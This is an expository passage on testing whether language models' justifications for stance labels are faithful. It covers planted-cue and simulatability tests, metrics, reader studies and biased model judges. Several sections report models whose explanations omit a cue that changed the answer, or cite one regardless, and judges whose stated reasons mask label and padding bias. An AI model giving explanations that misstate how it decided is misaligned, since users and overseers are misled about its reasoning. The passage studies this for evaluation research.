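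Training can also teach a model to cite a cue whether or not it affected the answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on explanations backed by experiments, then tested them on posts where the user had added an opinion. Qwen3-8B cited that opinion in 84% of the cases where it had changed the answer, but also in 82% of those where it hadn't. On other behavior, the trained models' explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations made specific claims that were often wrong.

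### How explanations can help and still omit a cue

These gains are compatible with experiments in which models follow a planted cue and never mention it, because the two kinds of test cover different cases. A simulatability score averages over many changes, most of which have nothing to do with the cue, while a planted-cue test includes only cases where the cue mattered.

Suppose a test has 1,000 changed posts, 20 of which differ from the original only by a party hashtag that reverses the label. Without justifications, the observer predicts 700 labels correctly. The justifications describe the role of wind farms and warming fairly well, which helps the observer correct 100 errors on the other 980 posts. None of them includes the hashtag, and the observer gets 10 more of those 20 posts wrong. The total is now 790, a normalized gain of 90 / 300 = 30%. Justifications that always omit the hashtag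 can therefore produce about the same gain as Claude Opus 4.5 achieved.

Hase and Potts saw a small version of this pattern in one model. Before training, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning on SNLI improved predictions about ordinary changes by 1.5 points, but it let the observer detect only 12% of the answers that a cue had altered. Mayne and colleagues warn that their score describes the average case and may not be enough where a rare failure would be serious.

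A justification can predict a model's labels well and still give the wrong reason for them. The classifier described earlier answers "favor" whenever a post contains "wind farms". The justification "The author supports clean energy" would predict most of its labels, because people who mention wind farms often support clean energy. The mistake would show only on a post where the two differ, such as one that mentions wind farms but opposes clean energy.

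### A version for stance labels

The changes to a post should therefore include some where the stated reason and a likely shortcut lead to different labels. For the winter post and its usual justification, they could be:

| Change | Label the justification suggests | Label from the "wind farms" rule |
|---|---|---|
| "wind farms" becomes "solar panels" | Favor | Not favor |
| "cut the money for" becomes "spend more money on" | Not favor | Favor |
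| The target becomes "cutting support for green energy" | Against | Favor |
| "No snow" becomes "Hardly any snow" | Favor | Favor |

The last change is useful because it should not affect the label, so an observer who always expects a different label will get it wrong. VAST is a good source of real examples for new targets, since many of its comments have labels for more than one target.

The test could then run as follows:

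1. Record the model's label and justification for each original post, using the same prompt as in normal use.
2. Run the model several times on each changed version, in new sessions and without the earlier justification. Use the most common label as the answer to predict.
3. Show observers the original post, its label and the changed version, and ask them to predict the new label.
4. Show other observers the same material with the justification, and a third group the same material with a justification from a different model that gave the same original label.
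5. Require a prediction every time, so that a justification cannot raise the score by making observers more willing to answer.
6. Compare the groups' accuracy for each type of change, and separately for labels that changed and labels that stayed the same.

Suppose observers predict the model's labels correctly 60% of the time without a justification, 72% with the model's own and 70% with the other model's. The normalized gains are 12/40 = 30% and 10/40 = 25%. Both models' justifications help observers, but only 5 of the 30 percentage points depend on which model wrote them.

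The repeated runs in step 2 also show the highest score a predictor could reach. Mayne and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B repeatedly and found that an observer who always predicted the model's most common answer would reach a normalized gain of only 77.8%, because the model's answers varied. A stance model that alternates between "neutral" and "against" on the same post would limit the score in the same way, even if its justifications were good.

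## Judging justifications with readers, reference texts and model judges

Few papers on stance detection run any of the tests above. Most compare a model's justifications with reference texts, or have people or another language model rate them. These evaluations can show that a justification is clear and fits the post and the label, but they provide much less evidence of whether it is faithful, because most don't test what the label depended on.

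### Three measures with three winners

In *FarExStance*, Zarharan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) collected 26,307 Farsi examples, each pairing a claim with a news article or social media post. Annotators labeled each text "agree", "disagree", "discuss" or "unrelated" and selected the fewest sentences that would justify the label. For unrelated texts, the reference explanation is always the same sentence stating that the text does not report the claim.

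The researchers had several models label news articles and explain the labels, then scored the explanations with two kinds of automatic measure. ROUGE-L compares an explanation with the reference by finding the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. The coherence measures use a separate model to check whether one text follows from another or contradicts it. An explanation has strong coherence if the claim follows from it. Except when the label is "disagree", it has weak coherence if none of its sentences contradicts the claim. It has local coherence if no two of its sentences contradict each other.

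For the human ratings, the researchers themselves read 72 explanations from each system. They saw the claim and the explanation but not the article, and chose the label that the explanation suggested. They also recorded whether the explanation was complete. The Overall Explanation Score combines four percentages:

OES = (G + P + C + T) / 3

G is the F1 of the suggested labels against the correct ones, and P is their F1 against the model's own labels. C is the share of perfect explanations, and T is the share that covered everything needed before the model ran out of space. The sum is divided by three because C and T are alternatives.

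| Source of explanation | ROUGE-L | Strong coherence | Weak coherence | OES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B, trained on the dataset | 17.5 | 5.2 | 79.8 | 71.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with examples | 11.2 | 1.2 | 63.6 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 8.8 | 21.5 | 82.6 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o, without examples | 6.0 | 31.4 | 75.3 | 84.2 |
| A second annotator | 28.1 | 3.5 | 79.9 | 69.1 |
| Reference sentences | – | 8.5 | 77.8 | 88.5 |

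Aya came closest to the references because it had trained on them. The references are sentences copied from articles, so a model that explains its label in its own words scores badly even if it is right. A second annotator following the same guidelines reached only 28.1.

GPT-4o scored highest on strong and weak coherence, probably because it often restated the claim. But a good explanation for "disagree" should contradict the claim and therefore fail on strong coherence. The reference sentences scored 8.5 on strong coherence and 88.5 with human raters, so a high strong-coherence score is little evidence of a good explanation.

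Claude had the best human score of any model but scored only 28.2% on local coherence. Its explanations often reached the length limit, and their length may explain the low coherence score. A five-sentence explanation contains ten pairs of sentences, so if the checking model wrongly flagged 10% of pairs as contradictory, only about 35% of such explanations would pass.

The human score is also biased because G, like COLA's explanation test, compares explanations with the correct labels instead of the model's own. Claude with examples scored higher than GPT-4o without them mainly because of G, where it led by 82.9 to 73.7. The two tied on completeness, with C and T adding up to 93.1 for both. P uses the model's own labels, but an explanation can score well on it through label leakage alone. With 72 explanations per system, the 3.6-point gap between the two models could also easily be due to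 chance.

Human raters noticed missing details. One claim was that a border guard commander had announced the return of two hostages. GPT-4o correctly answered "agree" but explained only that the hostages had returned. Because the explanation left out the commander, the raters thought it suggested "discuss".

### Readers who never saw the article

Saha and colleagues ran a larger reader study on their system, which combines the pro and con labels of an article's sentences. The system arranges the sentences in a tree, with the main points near the top and the sentences that develop them below. Before combining the labels, it removes sentences that are not similar enough to the claim. If a phrase such as "I don't think" introduces a clause, the system drops the phrase and reverses the clause's label. It then works up the tree, combining each sentence's confidence with those of the sentences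 below it.

For two sentences on the same side with confidences p and q, the combined confidence is

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

In the article on capitalism, the clause "capitalism allows a free society" has a confidence of 0.79 for pro. A later clause about unfair competition counts as pro with a confidence of 0.84 after the reversal. Combining the two gives 0.66 / 0.70 ≈ 0.95. The formula treats sentences as independent evidence, so an article that makes the same point three times, at 0.70 each, reaches 0.93.

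For the study, Saha and colleagues showed crowd workers up to ten sentences from the tree, alongside texts of similar length from two summarizers, T5 and MatchSum. The articles were *New York Times* opinion pieces that the system had labeled correctly. In the main survey, 52 workers scored the explanations from 1 to 5. These are the averages for the longest articles:

| System | Informativeness | Coverage | Non-redundancy | Overall quality |
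|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 2.76 | 3.37 | 2.66 | 2.29 |
| MatchSum | 2.84 | 3.24 | 2.64 | 2.82 |
| Stance tree | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.35 | 3.60 |

An earlier survey with 72 different workers tested a version that kept every sentence in the tree. On short articles, workers ranked MatchSum first for overall quality more often, by a margin of 56 points. The margin disappeared on medium-length articles.

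The workers saw the claim, the label and the explanations, but not the article. Saha and colleagues admit that the workers couldn't have noticed a crucial argument that all three systems missed. They argue that this matters less for a ranking than for absolute scores. That is fair for arguments that every system missed, but the workers also couldn't tell whether a sentence was central to the article or taken out of context.

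The presentation may also have helped the stance tree. In the example question, each of the tree's sentences ends with "(con)", the label whose justification the workers were judging, and indentation shows how the sentences are structured. The summarizers' sentences have neither feature, and T5's text breaks off mid-sentence.

Readers can still notice when an explanation doesn't support its label. One article opposes the claim that anti-white bias is a problem, but it begins with points that seem to support the claim. The tree selected none of the opposing arguments, and workers gave the tree's explanation a very low score, though they scored the summaries even lower.

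Another result is better evidence of what the system uses. When Saha and colleagues required sentences to be more similar to the claim, the system removed 77% of them instead of 35%, but macro-F1 fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. This resembles a test of sufficiency, since the system scored almost as well with the remaining 23% of sentences. It doesn't show how many individual labels changed.

### Explained labels in search results

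In *Explainable Cross-Topic Stance Detection for Search Results*, Draws, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2023) tested how explanations affect people who use stance labels. Each of the 291 participants read 20 search results on topics such as vegetarianism and school uniforms, and tried to predict whether a classifier had labeled each result against, neutral or in favor. Half of the classifier's labels were wrong. The explanations were highlighted words or bar charts of word importance, not generated text, and some participants unknowingly received random explanations.

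Participants predicted 45% of the labels correctly when they saw random explanations. Five of the eight real methods, including LIME applied to two language models, raised this to between 58% and 68%. The other three scored between 37% and 42%, which was not significantly different from random explanations. Whether participants saw highlights or bar charts made no detectable difference.

Most participants (74%) agreed at least somewhat that the explanations had helped them understand the classifier. Draws and colleagues found no evidence that this depended on which explanations people had seen, even though some explanations were random words. Asking people only whether an explanation helped could therefore give a useless method a good score.

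Draws and colleagues chose 20 results on which all four of their classifiers gave the same label. Highlights from one classifier could therefore help people predict another's label just as well, so the study can't show which highlights were faithful to which model.

People also tend to prefer written explanations to highlights. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared the two for detecting fake reviews, and readers rated generated text higher on all six qualities, including how understandable and satisfying it was. Given how people reacted to random highlights, this preference supports writing explanations in sentences, but it isn't evidence that the explanations are true.

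Explained labels can also change what people read. In *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People*, Wu, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 203 people with strong opinions either plain search results, results with stance labels, or results with labels and highlighted words. Both kinds of label led people to click on a wider range of views, but the study found no evidence that their opinions changed systematically. A follow-up, *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024), also found more varied clicks among people who clicked on at least one result, especially when the results leaned to one side.

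Wu and colleagues showed only results that their classifier had labeled correctly, although its macro-F1 was 0.72. Users of a real search engine would also see wrong labels and explanations for them. In Draws and colleagues' study, 22 participants worried that explanations would discourage critical thinking, and 13 worried that people would use the labels to find only views they already held.

### Using a language model as the judge

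Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model to rate explanations. The model usually generates reasons for its ratings, and those reasons may be no more faithful than the explanations it rates.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this on summaries. They gave five open models pairs of summaries that one language model had written to say the same thing in different words, and asked them to pick the better one or declare a tie. They then changed only the labels attached to the summaries, such as labels that attributed each one to a language model or an older program.

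When the summaries had no labels, judges that gave a direct verdict almost never declared a tie, even though the summaries had the same content. When these judges first saw false labels and then learned the true ones, they changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. The texts had not changed, so the judges were reacting to the labels.

Tapwal and colleagues also padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more confident tone. They compared three ways of judging:

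| Method | Verdicts that moved towards the padded or confident summary |
|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 4 to 11 points |
| Reasoning through set criteria first | 8 to 14 points |
| Quoting evidence first | 0 to 2 points |

The criteria were accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. They made the bias worse, perhaps because judges can mistake padding for completeness and confidence for fluency. Up to 70% of these judges' explanations used language that matched the planted cue, for example by praising padding as detail.

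In the third method, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts, and cannot edit them afterwards. It then scores the summaries using only those notes. This method also reduced how often the verdict changed after the true labels appeared, to between 5% and 22%.

These judges had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the results have no confidence intervals. Larger judges may do better. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) rated up to 98% of GPT-4o's explanations of its own verdicts as high quality, compared with 80% to 86% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's explanations often failed to match its verdict. But the paper assessed explanations by reading them, so it couldn't detect cues that a judge used but didn't mention.

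A stance justification argues for an answer, so it can also sway the judge rating it. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings from people and 13,600 from language models of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. Model-written arguments for an answer raised its ratings from both people and models, and arguments against it lowered them. A judge that reads "The author calls the money for wind farms a disgrace" may start to find "against" reasonable for the winter post. The judge should therefore label the post before seeing the justification.

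Researchers can test a model judge by giving it explanations with known flaws. In *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (2026), replacing parts of explanations with generic statements lowered the judge's ratings of their usefulness. That shows the judge can detect vagueness, which is easier than detecting a specific but false reason. For stance, better test cases would be a fluent justification for the wrong label, one that invents a detail, and a padded copy of a good one. The judge should rate the first two lower than a good justification, and the padded copy no higher than its original. Researchers should also hide which model wrote each text from the judge.

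### Checking a justification against the post

Whether a justification describes the post accurately is easier to judge than its overall quality. Consider this one for the winter post:

> The author complains about a snowless winter and the governor's cuts to wind farms. People who defend wind farms usually worry about the climate.

A checker, either a person or a model, splits it into separate statements and looks for the words in the post that support each one:

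| Statement | Words in the post | Result |
|---|---|---|
| There was no snow | "No snow again this winter" | Supported |
| The author objects to cuts to wind farms | "cut the money for wind farms. What a disgrace" | Supported |
| The governor is making the cuts | None | Invented |
| People who defend wind farms usually worry about the climate | None | Assumption |

Proof-Before-Preference suggests a good order of work, in which the checker copies out the supporting words before deciding whether they are enough. A simple program can then confirm that each quotation appears in the post. The checker should mark assumptions separately instead of counting them as errors, because many stance labels depend on them.

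A justification can quote a post correctly and still misread it, so the checker must confirm both that the quoted words appear in the post and that they support the stated stance in context. *MPVStance* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tweet saying that scientists talk about climate change a lot but that the economy and healthcare are more pressing. A model might cite the mention of scientists as evidence that the tweet's author is concerned about the climate, although the tweet plays the issue down.

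*MPVStance* builds such questions into the classifier. A model answers, checks its answer from eleven angles, including logic and relevance to the target, and then revises it. On VAST, this raised one model's macro-F1 from 81.5 to 83.1. With irrelevant questions instead, the score fell to 75.7, lower than with no check. The experiments measured only the labels, so they don't show whether the final justifications were better grounded.

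Automatic counts can help with large samples. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), on fact-checking, measures how many important passages an explanation mentions, how much else it mentions, and whether it fits the label. It also uses rankings by 12 readers, because an explanation can cover the passages chosen as important and still omit something that matters.

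Checking against the post can catch invented details, but a justification can pass and still be unfaithful.

### Usefulness as an alternative aim

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that researchers have concentrated too much on plausibility and faithfulness. They want explanations to be "actionable", meaning that they help people make better decisions, and they consider existing faithfulness tests unsuitable for models that explain themselves. Their case is a reply to the three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified:

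- The same model can give different answers to the same input, so one run proves little about its reasoning.
- Tiny changes can alter an answer. Removing a comma may do it, so a change of label after an edit need not mean that the edited words mattered.
- A model may answer from what it learned in training. It can keep predicting a sentiment after every emotional word has gone, so removing words is an unreliable way to find what it used.

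The first two objections are reasons to use better controls, such as repeated runs and a comparison with a harmless edit like removing a comma. The third is weaker, as Herrewijnen and colleagues partly concede. If the explanation is that a phrase determined the label, but the label stays the same without that phrase, that is evidence against the explanation, unless other parts of the post support the same label.

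They suggest treating a justification as an argument for a person to weigh, rather than as a report of how the model decided. For the winter post, a model could argue for both "favor" and "neutral", and an analyst could then choose the label. The analyst can judge both arguments by reading the post, so what caused the model to write them matters little for this purpose.

Faithfulness matters much more when the justification is meant to help someone decide whether to accept the model's label. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and call usefulness a complement to faithfulness. They also warn that a persuasive explanation can make a wrong answer look right.

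*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged whether a model's answer was correct without being able to check it directly. Reasoning traces, summaries of them and explanations written afterwards could all make wrong answers harder to detect. Readers who can see the text being classified may be harder to mislead. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, annotators rated the content of explanations lower when the text had been misclassified, even when the writing was fluent. But an analyst with a million labeled posts will read very few of them, and so is closer to the people in the first experiment.

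A test of usefulness therefore has to report right and wrong labels separately. Suppose a model labels 80 posts correctly and 20 incorrectly, and an analyst decides which labels to accept:

| | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without justifications | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |
| With justifications | 78 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 82 |

The justifications improve the total by two decisions, so they would seem useful to someone who measured only the total, but the analyst now accepts 16 wrong labels instead of 10.

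The false-trust experiment also showed people the points for and against the model's answer. This produced the least false trust, and people remained good at telling right answers from wrong ones. For the winter post, the points against the model's answer might be that the author never mentions the climate and could simply miss skiing.
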